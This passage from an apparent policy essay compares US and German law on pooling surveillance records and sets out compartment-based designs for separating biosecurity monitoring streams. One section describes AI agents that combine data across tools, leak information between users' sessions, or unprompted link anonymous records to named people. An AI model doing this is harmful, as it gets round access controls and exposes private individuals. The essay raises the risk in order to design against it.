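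Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, reports that some lower courts then accepted the mosaic theory and others rejected it. In cases involving cameras on utility poles, a federal judge in Wisconsin held in 2018 that filming a man's back yard was not a search, while a judge in Massachusetts held in 2019 that filming the front of a woman's house for months was. In 2022, a full appeals court allowed the Massachusetts footage as evidence but split three to three on whether the filming was a search.

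### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr accepts that combined data can reveal intimate details, but he objects that nobody can say how a court should add it up. Suppose a tracker switches on for one hour a day over 28 days. A judge could call that 28 days of surveillance or 28 hours. In the Jones case, investigators tracked Jones by GPS, watched him in person, filmed the door of his club, tapped phones and collected four months of phone mast records. A judge would have to decide which of these to add to the GPS data. If the limit is seven days and the police continue for ten, it is unclear whether the judge should exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. Such a rule is also hard for officers to follow, because an act that was lawful when they did it can later become part of a search.

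For pooled records, Kerr's most important question is when a mosaic comes into existence. American courts have traditionally regulated how the government acquires information and left it free to analyze what it has lawfully acquired. The *Jones* opinions use the words "catalog" and "aggregated", which suggest that analysis matters too. Kerr asks whether a mosaic exists if the government collects a great deal of data but never puts it in one database, or puts it in one database but never analyzes it. He also asks what happens when a company collects the data and the government only analyzes it. A catastrophe monitor would present a case close to this last one, because DNA suppliers and phone companies would collect most of the records.

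Some of the early replies to Kerr were weak. One group of scholars wrote that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges", and several prominent academics observed in a brief that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere. Christopher Slobogin gave a fuller answer by drafting a model statute with different requirements for different lengths of surveillance, such as 20 minutes or 48 hours. But a legislature can pick a round number for convenience, while a court has to explain why the Constitution requires it.

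Other scholars tried to set the threshold scientifically. *When Enough is Enough* argues that judging each piece of data separately misses the real harm of long surveillance, which is the composite picture. One of its authors explained in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that the team used computer science to ask whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Kerr criticized the paper. A threshold found this way might answer his question about duration, but it could differ depending on what an observer wants to learn, and judges would still have to decide which kinds of surveillance to add together.

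At least one court has considered what police can learn by combining different surveillance methods. Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph most of the city from planes, in images that showed each person only as a dot. Analysts could follow a dot and then use street cameras and license-plate readers to identify the person. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held by 8 votes to 7 that looking at the aerial data was a search, partly because of what police could deduce by combining it with these other sources. The court didn't have to decide how many days of tracking would count as a search. But the planes recorded movement, so the case doesn't show that a court would treat combined records of purchases and phone calls the same way.

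Kerr proposes that courts treat a technique as always a search or never one, and leave the rest to legislatures. He fears that a vague constitutional rule would discourage legislators from writing clearer ones.

### Two hours of location data

In 2026 the Supreme Court adopted the kind of rule Kerr had recommended, at least for phone locations. The case began in May 2019, when a robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been on his phone beforehand, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search for phones within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters.

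Google first supplied tracks for 19 users without their names. The police chose 9 and received two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle, still without names. Three of the 9 tracks led to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. The police then asked for the names of 3 users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Two hours at one reading every two minutes is 60 readings per person. De Montjoye and colleagues needed only four readings to single out most people, though theirs came from random times, and 60 consecutive readings repeat much of the same information.

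In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result, but because the data was Chatrie's property. Kagan first pointed out that a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer. She then went further and wrote that, where the Fourth Amendment protects something, it doesn't matter how much the government learns or how revealing it is. The Court's leading wiretap case, for example, involved only 18 minutes of recordings.

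Kagan also used Kerr's questions to argue against the government's position. If the exempt period were six hours, she asked, could an officer take a whole morning of data, skip half an hour, and then take the whole afternoon? Would the allowance double if state and federal investigators both wanted data? Kerr had raised such puzzles to argue that judges shouldn't add up small intrusions, whereas Kagan concluded that judges shouldn't exempt small intrusions.

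Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may be the practical end of the mosaic theory. The law firm reasons that if two hours of location data is already a search, a defendant has no need to argue about the cumulative effect of a month. Kagan also wrote in the opinion that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", because an officer can't know the results in advance. That principle is hard to reconcile with the mosaic theory more generally, because the theory requires judges to look back at what the combined data revealed.

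But the reasoning in *Chatrie* still depends on aggregation. Kagan worried less about the two hours of data than about the database they came from, which held all of a user's movements and gave the government "a virtual panopticon". The justices in *Jones* had added up what the police took, while the Court in *Chatrie* looked at everything the police could have taken. A lawyer challenging a pool of chip, DNA and phone records could argue that even a small query is a search because the pool is so extensive. However, the search in *Chatrie* occurred when the police made Google hand over data from its database, and a query of records the government already has involves no such demand.

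### What *Chatrie* leaves open

The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so it isn't yet clear what a valid geofence warrant requires. Google has since moved Location History onto users' own phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow and incremental, while Justice Alito predicted "seismic waves" in his dissent.

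The first of two gaps that matter for pooled records is data that an agency buys. According to Just Security, *Chatrie* does not address whether the government may buy information as revealing as anything it could get with a warrant. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think it makes little sense for the answer to depend on whether the government paid. They argue that if people keep their privacy rights when an app collects their location, a sale shouldn't remove those rights. However, a willing seller is different from a company under a court order, and agencies can claim that the data identifies an advertising code instead of a person. Laperruque and Ringrose expect litigation to take years, partly because the purchases are secret, and would prefer that Congress act.

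The second gap concerns data that isn't about location. The Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, so the Constitution still allows the government to obtain bank records and lists of dialed numbers without a warrant. Alito found this hard to defend. Card payments can reveal someone's religion, politics and illnesses as clearly as a phone's movements do, and he asked whether police now need a warrant for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He added that a single company may run a person's phone plan, maps, payments and shopping, and has reasons to combine the data, which makes it even harder to distinguish between kinds of record.

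Commentators have tried to derive a test from the opinion. Laperruque and Ringrose read it as protecting data that is highly sensitive and that the customer did not share for the company's own use. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), suggests that the third-party doctrine may not apply to an exhaustive record of someone's life, to data that people can't avoid producing, or to data they regard as their own. He points out that banks and phones were indispensable in the 1970s too. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also describes the decision as casting serious doubt on the doctrine for digital data. But these tests all classify records one type at a time, so none of them covers a file that combines several unprotected types.

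### Germany: analysis as a separate intrusion

In 1983 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognized a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people should generally decide for themselves who may use their personal data. The court reasoned that no data is trivial any longer, because a computer can give any item new significance by linking it to others. This reasoning makes the mosaic effect the basis of the right. Collecting, storing, transferring and analyzing personal data are therefore each intrusions on that right, and the state needs a legal justification for each.

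The court applied this to pooling on April 24, 2013, after a retired judge challenged Germany's counter-terrorism database. Police forces and intelligence services across the country contributed records on people with suspected links to terrorism. Basic entries included names, birth dates and addresses, while extended entries could also include phone numbers, bank accounts, religion and skill with explosives. An official who searched for a name could see the basic entry but normally had to request anything more from the agency that held the file.

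The court accepted this basic structure because its main purpose was to show officials which agency to ask. But it read the constitution as generally barring police and intelligence services from exchanging data. Intelligence services may watch people early, secretly and on slight grounds, partly because they can't arrest anyone. Police can use force, so they usually need a specific reason before they investigate. If police could freely obtain intelligence files, they would get information they could not lawfully have collected themselves. The court therefore allowed exchanges for use in actual police operations only when they serve an exceptionally important public interest.

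Part of the ruling applies directly to joined records. The law had let officials search the extended entries by characteristics, such as a certain religion combined with a certain skill, and see the names of everyone who matched. The court ruled that such a search was allowed to show which agency held a relevant file, but not to immediately reveal who the file was about. The legislature later added a power to mine the database for new connections, and in 2020 the court struck down a central part of it because the law didn't require a suspicion based on specific facts.

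The judgment of February 16, 2023 dealt with software that automatically connects police records. Hesse's police used a platform built by Palantir thousands of times a year, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis. The police had lawfully collected the records, which covered witnesses and victims as well as suspects. The court held that analyzing them was still a separate intrusion, because it could produce new knowledge about a person, in some cases a nearly full profile. It also warned that wrong connections could lead the police to people who had done nothing wrong.

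How much justification the police need depends on what data the software uses and how it analyzes that data. For far-reaching analysis, the law must require an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. Facts must point to the kind of harm expected and to particular people who may be involved. If the legislature strictly limits the data and the methods, a weaker reason can be enough. Neither Hamburg's law nor Hesse's met these standards. The court voided Hamburg's law and let Hesse keep using its law, with restrictions, until the state had written a new one.

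In October 2024 the court found that federal law set too low a bar for storing data about accused people in an information system that police forces share. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also adopted Palantir's software, and in July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, which had supported the 2023 case, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law.

### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

European Union law adds purpose limitation, which applies to companies as well as governments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". To judge whether a later use is compatible with those purposes, it must consider the connection between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards in place.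 The American "routine use" exception also depends on compatibility, but the GDPR gives judges more criteria for assessing it. European regulators advised in 2013 that a purpose such as "IT-security" is usually too vague, and "preventing catastrophes" probably would be too.

Purpose limitation has wide security exceptions. A parliament can pass a law allowing data to be used for an incompatible purpose if this is necessary and proportionate for public security, defense or the prevention of crime. Police work falls under a separate directive, which lets police reuse data for another police purpose under similar conditions. National security is outside EU law, so an intelligence agency that analyzes its own files is bound only by its country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. In practice, a government could still pool the three streams, but it would have to pass a law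 authorizing this.

The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the national security exception for phone records. In 2014 it struck down a directive that required companies to keep everyone's metadata, because such data "taken as a whole" can allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives. In 2020 it held that EU law applies even when a state orders phone companies to give data to its intelligence agencies, and that the state may not demand everyone's traffic and location data indiscriminately. A government facing a serious and genuine threat to national security may still order companies to retain such data for a limited time.

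### Both approaches applied to the three streams

American law would probably let officials assemble most of Anna Weber's record without a warrant. Regulations require the export filing, and it mainly concerns goods. She sent the DNA sequence to a supplier to read and make, so it fails the second half of Laperruque and Ringrose's test. A lawyer could argue that a sequence is more like a private document than a phone number, and a court might agree. The numbers she called are unprotected under *Smith*. After *Chatrie*, however, the Constitution requires a warrant for the mast records that place her near the hospital on Thursdays. Even without those records, an analyst could still infer her project from the rest.

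In Germany, each transfer into the pool and each analysis of it would need its own legal basis. If a supplier reported an order that matched a dangerous virus, and the buyer had no credible explanation, those facts might well justify combining that buyer's records. A scan of everybody in the pool for worrying combinations would have no such facts to justify it, because its purpose is to find them. German law would allow an investigation of Weber once something pointed to her, but would probably forbid the scan that first identified her. A legislature might be able to make a very limited version lawful, such as a check of whether a name appears on two lists.

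| Situation | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst joins lawfully held chip, DNA and call records on one person | Probably not a new search | A separate intrusion that needs a legal basis |
| Software scans the whole pool for suspicious combinations | No settled constitutional limit | Needs an identifiable danger, unless the law strictly limits data and methods |
| Intelligence service gives its metadata to the police | Mostly a matter for statutes and agency rules | Allowed only for an exceptionally important interest |
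| The person is a foreign scientist living abroad | Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply | Constitutional protection for communications still applies, as the court held in 2020 |
| The record concerns only a company | Some protection for its private papers | Weaker protection than for a person |

The German threshold can hinder catastrophe monitoring, which often aims to notice a person before any fact points to them. The German court's judgment also came slowly, about six years after Hesse's police began using the software in 2017.

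The two countries also differ in who can bring a case. The retired judge in Germany didn't have to prove his name was in the counter-terrorism database, because the court accepted that people can't know what a secret file contains. Two months earlier, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

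## How compartments and need-to-know rules keep streams apart

A lawsuit can begin only after somebody has joined the records. Day to day, keeping the records separate depends on the agencies' internal rules about who may open which file. Intelligence agencies have used such rules for decades so that one spy or careless clerk can't give away everything. With some changes, the same rules could limit what any one official learns about Anna Weber.

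### Getting into a compartment

Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an American official may see classified information only if an agency has cleared her as trustworthy, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she has a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that she requires that specific information for a lawful government task.

Even an official with a security clearance must be specifically admitted to a compartment. Much intelligence is "sensitive compartmented information". *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), a directive from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence, defines this as material about sources, methods or analytical processes that needs its own formal access system.

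The Department of Defense's security manual *DoDM 5105.21-V3* (2012, amended 2020) sets out how people are admitted to a compartment. Suppose the department ran the DNA monitor as a compartment and an analyst needed to join. His office may nominate him only if his work requires the material. Investigators check his background, and a central office of adjudicators decides whether he is eligible. Separately, a senior intelligence official decides whether he has a need-to-know, and can't delegate that decision. The analyst then signs a nondisclosure statement that binds him for life. A security officer briefs him on what the compartment protects and how to find out whether a colleague is also in it, and records his admission in a central database.

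Separating the decision about an analyst's character from the decision about need-to-know would be useful for monitoring. Adjudicators make the first, and the senior official, who knows what the analyst is working on, makes the second. A trustworthy person without a relevant task gets no access, and under the manual nobody has a need-to-know "solely by virtue of rank, title, or position".

An analyst admitted to a compartment must still look up and pass on only what the assignment requires. Nobody approves each lookup, so this depends on the analyst's honesty and on whether anyone reads the file-access logs. Those logs are needed to find out who opened a file, because the central database shows only who could have opened it.

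When the analyst changes jobs, the security officer must cancel his access and debrief him. At the debriefing, he hears the relevant espionage laws again, acknowledges that his duty of secrecy continues, and signs a form. People who need a compartment for one task can get access for up to 180 days, with an end date set in advance. Temporary access would suit a monitoring investigation well because nobody has to remember to remove it, though the analyst will still know what he read.

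Officials can skip most of these rules in an emergency, and an engineered outbreak would surely qualify as one. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head or a delegate can disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it. ODNI limits this to cases where the normal channels would take too long, which generally means that officials have less than 12 hours. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and only while the emergency lasts. It must normally tell whoever produced the information about the disclosure within 24 hours.

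### Classification by compilation

The executive order also has a rule about the mosaic effect itself. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items don't reveal and that meets the usual standards for secrecy. In the notation used earlier, they have to find something in

$$I(A \cup B) \setminus \big(I(A) \cup I(B)\big)$$

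which is whatever an analyst can infer from the two sets of records together but from neither alone. They must then be able to describe how its disclosure could damage national security.

Suppose one agency publishes a list of laboratories that import AI processors, and another publishes a list of laboratories that may hold certain viruses. A thief could choose a target by finding the laboratories that appear on both. Officials could classify the combined list, but if the two original lists stayed public, anyone could still combine them, and with a language model this might cost a few dollars.

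The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives issued appeal procedures under it (ISOO 2026). No president appears to have replaced it since.

Section 1.7(e) would do little to protect Weber. Under the order, damage means harm to national defense or foreign relations, so a compilation that reveals her hospital visits doesn't qualify for classification. If officials did classify her joined record for some other reason, she and her lawyer would have more trouble getting access to it, while any official with a clearance and a need-to-know could still read it.

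### Labels that a computer can enforce

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to be able to share a computer safely. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, turned the paper rules into mathematics. In their model, every reader and every document has a label with a level $\ell$, such as Secret or Top Secret, and a set of categories $K$, which work like compartments. A reader may open a document only if

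$$\ell_{\text{reader}} \ge \ell_{\text{document}} \quad \text{and} \quad K_{\text{document}} \subseteq K_{\text{reader}}$$

The second condition requires the reader to have every category on the document. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance and only the DNA category can't open a Secret file that carries both the DNA and chip categories.

The rule for writing is the reverse of the rule for reading. A person or program may write only to a document whose level is at least as high as their own and whose categories include all of theirs. Otherwise, a program with access to chip and DNA records could copy chip data into a file that every DNA analyst can read.

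These labels form a lattice, in which any two labels have a lowest label that covers both. If software joined Weber's three records, the result would carry all three categories, and only people in all three compartments could open it.

The writing rule also forbids tips, because a tip moves information out of the DNA compartment to chip analysts who lack the DNA category. Real systems allow certain trusted people or programs to break the rule, such as an officer who removes sensitive details from a report before releasing it, but there is no way to check mathematically whether the officer removed enough.

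Bell and LaPadula's reading rule takes no account of what someone has already read. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a model that does, based on practice in the financial industry. A consultant who has seen one bank's secrets shouldn't advise a rival bank, so their "Chinese wall" model puts competing companies' datasets into a conflict class. The consultant can open any one dataset in the class, but after that he can't open the others. He can still open datasets in other classes, such as an oil company's.

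If the three monitoring streams formed one conflict class, each analyst could read only one of them, and at least three people would have to cooperate to see everything. That might be too strict, since a DNA analyst could never move to the chip monitor. A looser rule would create a separate conflict class for each person in the records, so that an analyst who had read Weber's DNA orders could not read her chip records but could still read other people's. But the system could block her chip records only if someone had already identified them as hers, which is the linkage that the wall was meant to prevent.

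Brewer and Nash also restricted writing. If chip analysts and DNA analysts share a file of case notes, a chip analyst who adds a detail from a chip record passes it to the DNA analysts. Under the model, nobody who can read identifiable information from one dataset may write to another. This prevents the leak but makes the case notes nearly useless, because an analyst who has read any of the streams can't add to them.

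### The aggregation and inference problems

The Bell–LaPadula model labels a combination of two unclassified items "unclassified". That label can be wrong, which is why Section 1.7(e) exists. Database researchers call this the aggregation problem, and their usual example is an intelligence agency's phone book. The whole book reveals how the agency is organized and how many people work there, even if each number is harmless on its own. Employees could get around a limit of 50 numbers each by combining their lists or waiting for the count to reset.

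The inference problem arises when someone works out a forbidden fact from permitted answers. Suppose a joint database gives only totals, and only when the total is at least 10. An analyst asks how many people at Weber's institute appear in both the chip register and the DNA orders, and the answer is 14. He then asks how many of those 14 were not born on Weber's birthday, and the answer is 13. If nobody else at the institute shares her birthday, he now knows that she is in both lists, even though the rule permitted both answers.

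A stricter database would check each new question against the analyst's earlier ones. This can take an enormous amount of computation, and the database's designers would also have to guess what he knows from other sources, such as Weber's birthday. A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose he asks how many of five named people are in both lists, and the database refuses whenever the answer would reveal whether each of the five is in both. He can then infer from a refusal that the answer is zero or five, and if he already knows that one of them is in both lists, it must be five. A database can avoid this by using a rule for refusals that doesn't depend on the true answer, but it will then refuse many harmless questions too.

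### A design for the three monitors

One possible design for the three monitors combines these ideas. No government is known to use it, and its details and numbers are invented. A separate agency runs each monitor, and a registrar and a judge work outside all three agencies. The registrar knows who is in the records but can't read them. The judge decides whether one agency may ask another about a person.

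| Role | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA analyst | Sequences, order dates, type of institution, a code for each customer | Names, addresses, the other streams |
| Chip analyst | Number and type of processors, dates, country, a code for each owner | Names, street addresses, the other streams |
| Communications analyst | Times of calls, a code for each phone user | Names, phone numbers, locations, the other streams |
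| Registrar | Names and the codes for all three streams | Sequences, processors, calls |
| Judge | Tips, proposed questions, logs of every search | Names, unless the request is to reveal one |

The codes are pseudonyms, and they differ between streams. Weber might be D-9032 in the DNA records, C-4471 in the chip records and M-1185 in the phone records, so an analyst who obtained two of the files couldn't match them by code. The registrar computes each code as

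$$p_s = H(k_s, x)$$

where $x$ is an identifier such as a phone number, $k_s$ is a secret key for stream $s$, and $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The key is essential. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and without a key, a thief with one good graphics card could run all of them through the function in seconds and see which number produced which code.

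The registrar has to recognize that "Dr. Anna K. Weber" and "A Weber" are the same woman, so the design needs the kind of linkage described earlier, which makes errors. The registrar also knows which people appear in all three streams, and that knowledge is sensitive in itself. Cryptographic matching could reduce how much the registrar needs to know.

A tip may contain the customer's code, a type of concern chosen from a fixed list, the dates involved, the urgency, and a date for deleting the tip. It may not contain a sequence, a name or any of the underlying records. The sender should also mark the tip as not to be shared further. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency that receives another's classified information can usually pass it to a third agency without asking, unless the originating agency has marked it as requiring permission.

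A joint query is limited to one question about one code over a fixed period. The DNA supervisor signs to confirm that the case needs the answer, and the chip supervisor signs to confirm that the question is no broader than necessary. The registrar translates D-9032 into C-4471 only after both have signed and the judge has approved the query. In the Department of Defense's procedure, by contrast, officials inside the government decide who needs access, and they may want the answer themselves.

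### One order, from alert to decision

Suppose on a Monday in June, Weber orders another fragment of flu virus, and this time the supplier's software flags it. The supplier pauses the order and asks her about it. She says she is testing a drug, but the institute's biosafety officer is on leave, so the supplier can't confirm this. It sends her name to the registrar, gets back the code D-9032, and reports the order under that code.

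That afternoon, a DNA analyst looks up D-9032's orders from all suppliers, which no single supplier could do. The analyst finds the April fragments and sees that they and the new one would together cover most of a gene that the flu virus uses to infect cells. This is still far from a complete virus, but the analyst asks the supplier to keep the order on hold.

On Tuesday, the analyst proposes a question for the chip monitor: does this customer control more than 50 advanced AI processors? Both supervisors sign, and the judge asks how much the answer would help. Suppose that one in 10,000 customers in this position is planning an attack, and that half of those planners have the processors. In the invented example used earlier, 5% of ordinary DNA customers also buy chips. An answer of "yes" would therefore multiply the odds by 10:

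$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{0.50}{0.05} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The customer would still almost certainly be innocent. The judge allows the question because it is narrow, and on Wednesday the chip monitor answers "yes". The analyst then asks for D-9032's phone contacts. The judge refuses until someone tries harder to reach the institute.

On Thursday, the supplier reaches the biosafety officer's deputy, who confirms the project and mentions, unprompted, that it uses AI to design drug candidates. The supplier ships the order. The DNA monitor deletes the tip and the chip monitor's answer after 30 days, but the judge keeps the log.

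None of the analysts learned Weber's name, and nobody looked at her calls. The DNA analyst found out that D-9032 has processors, and the chip monitor's staff found out that someone was interested in C-4471. The most useful step was the conversation with the deputy, which required no pooled data.

If the deputy had never heard of the project, the judge could have let the registrar give Weber's name to the police, who would then have needed their own legal grounds to search her laboratory. The design causes delays, and three days could be too long if a real attacker already had the rest of the virus. An emergency procedure modeled on ODNI's could let the supervisors ask first and have the judge review the question within 24 hours.

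### Where the design breaks

Experts have repeatedly proved security protocols safe, and other experts have then broken them. According to *Security Science (SecSci)* (Pavlovic and Seidel, 2025), the proof and the attack were both logically sound in most such cases, but the attack used something missing from the proof's model of the system. The design above also leaves out several things.

Compartments keep streams apart only if nobody has access to all of them. But somebody has to maintain the computers, restore the backups and investigate misconduct, and senior officials often want to see everything. If each monitor has 50 analysts and 12 other people can open all three databases, privacy depends mainly on those 12 people. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, which probably helped him copy documents about so many programs. After his leaks, the NSA began requiring two people to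 act together for some administrative tasks. A similar rule would help the monitors, although two people can collude.

Contractors cause a related problem. Under the Department of Defense's manual, a contractor's employee can enter a compartment only if the contract calls for it and a government official confirms the need. But if one company runs two of the monitors under separate contracts, a few of its engineers may be able to reach both. The manual addresses a small version of this problem by barring military reservists who also work for contractors from using their reserve-duty access in their civilian jobs. Those who also have compartment access as contractors must attend a briefing on conflicts of interest and sign an acknowledgment, which seems a weak safeguard. A stronger rule would apply Brewer and Nash's wall to companies, so that a company that ran one monitor couldn't bid for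 another, but there may be too few qualified bidders.

Tips can leak through their timing. Suppose the DNA monitor flags 40 orders each working day, or about five an hour, and sends out any question within the hour. A network administrator who sees when messages arrive could notice a question about C-4471 and conclude that it concerns one of the last five flagged customers. The monitor could hide this by sending all its questions at the end of the day, which would leave 40 candidates. But this works only once. If the same person prompts a question on another day, the administrator can compare the two groups of 40. With 20,000 customers and flags that fall at random, the expected number of other people in both groups is

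$$39 \times \frac{40}{20{,}000} \approx 0.08$$

so the person who appears twice is probably C-4471. Fake questions about random codes would make this harder, but the chip monitor would then have to look up innocent people for no reason.

An analyst can also learn a lot by asking repeated questions. If 1,000 people are in both the chip and DNA lists, ten yes-or-no answers about D-9032 could single her out, provided each one halved the number of candidates. Each question might look reasonable by itself, especially if different supervisors signed them. The judge should therefore count all the answers about each person, whoever asked for them. A limit of three answers, for example, would be too low for a serious investigation, so analysts should be able to exceed it with a stronger justification.

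AI agents may be the hardest problem. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, an agent that can search both the chip and DNA databases is a reader with both categories, so everything it writes should carry both labels. In practice, people connect agents to many data sources so that the agents can combine information. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. It warns that agents can derive private facts by combining data from different tools, even when each source is harmless separately, and that systems serving several users can leak information from one user's session into another's. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, an agent usually connected an anonymous record to a named person even though nobody had asked it to.

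An agent's memory can also carry information between streams. If an agent takes notes on DNA orders on Monday and a chip analyst uses the same agent on Tuesday, the notes can pass information to the analyst even though the agent has access to only one database at a time. Brewer and Nash's record of what a reader has seen would have to stay with the agent's memory and any copies of it. Training a model on one stream could also leave traces of the records in the model. But an agent has one advantage over a human analyst, who can't forget Weber's order on request. An operator can start the agent with no memory, give it one question and erase everything afterward.

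The classification rules don't yet deal directly with AI systems that combine information from different compartments. In a March notice, ISOO (2026) barred officials from entering classified information into AI systems not approved for it, including those connected to the internet. The notice has no specific rule for combining compartments in an approved system. The general need-to-know rule still applies, but the Obama administration wrote it for "a person" who can sign a nondisclosure agreement.

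### Why the enforcer has to be outside

Agencies developed compartments to keep their secrets from adversaries and spies. ODNI's directive gives the purpose as protecting the intelligence agencies' own people, mission, capabilities and information. An agency has good reason to enforce such rules because it suffers if they fail. If the compartments are meant to protect Weber from the agencies, the agencies have an incentive to open them, because that would make their analysts' work easier and she would bear most of the harm.

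The existing system leaves nearly every decision to the executive branch. Its officials decide who needs to know what, and the Obama administration's order gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. The oversight office can inspect agencies, but for the most sensitive special programs, an agency head can allow access only to the office's director. Members of the public can request declassification and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, but the panel's members come from the executive branch, and an agency head who loses can appeal to the president.

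A monitoring law would therefore have to put the judge and the registrar outside the agencies they check and bar those agencies from dismissing them. The registrar's keys matter more than the power to inspect, because an agency can ignore a critical report but can't easily translate D-9032 into C-4471 without the registrar. It could still try to identify Weber from the details of her orders, so the judge also needs to see the search logs.

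The judge could also tell people afterward that officials had joined their records. Notice would give Weber the evidence the challengers in *Clapper* lacked. But it could warn a real plotter, so the judge would need the power to delay it, and agencies would probably ask for a delay in most cases.

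## What separation costs in missed threats, and what pooling costs in return

The rules that kept analysts from learning Weber's name would also slow them down if she were planning an attack. How much that delay matters depends on how much better analysts can pick out attackers with several streams than with one. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers that are all invented except the 260 million adults.

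### How much a second flag is worth

Suppose that 10 of the 260 million adults are planning an attack, and that each of the three monitors flags 60% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. This assumes that every monitor covers every adult, which might be true of phone metadata but would not be true of chip or DNA records. An analyst with one stream gets 6 real threats and 260,000 false alarms. If an investigator needs a week to clear each person, the false alarms would occupy 5,000 investigators for a year.

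If the analyst can see all three streams and looks only at people whom all three monitors flagged, the expected numbers are

$$10 \times 0.6^3 \approx 2.2 \text{ threats} \quad \text{and} \quad 260{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001^3 = 0.26 \text{ false alarms}$$

Almost no false alarms remain, but most of the threats are missed too. Requiring flags from any two of the three monitors works much better. It catches 6.5 threats and raises about 780 false alarms.

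These figures assume that the monitors make their mistakes independently, which they wouldn't. Suppose a second monitor flags 5% of the innocent people whom the first one flagged, and a third flags 20% of the people flagged by both. Requiring all three flags then produces 260,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2,600 false alarms, ten thousand times as many as before. The table applies the same overlap to every pair of monitors.

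| Who gets investigated | Threats found | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged by one particular monitor | 6 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| People flagged by at least one of the three | 9.4 | 779,000 | 744,000 |
| People flagged by at least two | 6.5 | 780 | 33,800 |
| People flagged by all three | 2.2 | 0.26 | 2,600 |

The first flag multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by 0.6/0.001, or 600. If the systems' errors are independent, the second and third flags do the same, and a person with three flags is probably guilty. With the overlap, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 12 and the third by only 3, so the odds are about 1,200 to 1 that a person with all three is innocent.

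The gain from pooling therefore depends mostly on whether the monitors are wrong about the same people, and they often would be. Weber buys processors, orders virus fragments and calls colleagues abroad because her job involves all three, and many of the 2,600 would be people like her. The planners' flags may overlap too. If six planners are careless and trip every monitor, while four are careful and trip none, pooling lets the analyst find the six with few false alarms but doesn't help her find the other four.

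The table's second row describes three agencies that never compare their findings. Together they have flagged 9.4 of the 10 planners, but nobody can tell which of 779,000 files to open first. A similar problem occurred before September 11.

### Two hijackers and "the wall"

In January 2000, the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the CIA had neither told the FBI about the visa nor put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist.

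On June 11, 2001, a CIA analyst and two FBI analysts met in New York with FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer. One of the FBI analysts showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why the men in them had been followed. The analyst had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them and he didn't volunteer the information. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

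In August, the other FBI analyst found the old CIA cables, and immigration officials confirmed that Mihdhar had come back. On August 28, the FBI's New York office received a request to find him, marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the Cole agents wanted to join the search, but the analyst who had shown the photographs told him he was kept out by "the wall", the rules that separated the FBI's intelligence work from its criminal cases. She thought he also had to destroy his copy of the request. The search went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and on September 11 he sent an inquiry to Los Angeles.

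The commission believed that the FBI might have found both men if it had used more resources and a different approach, since they were living under their real names. It said investigators would still have needed luck as well as skill, but that detaining the men could have derailed the plot.

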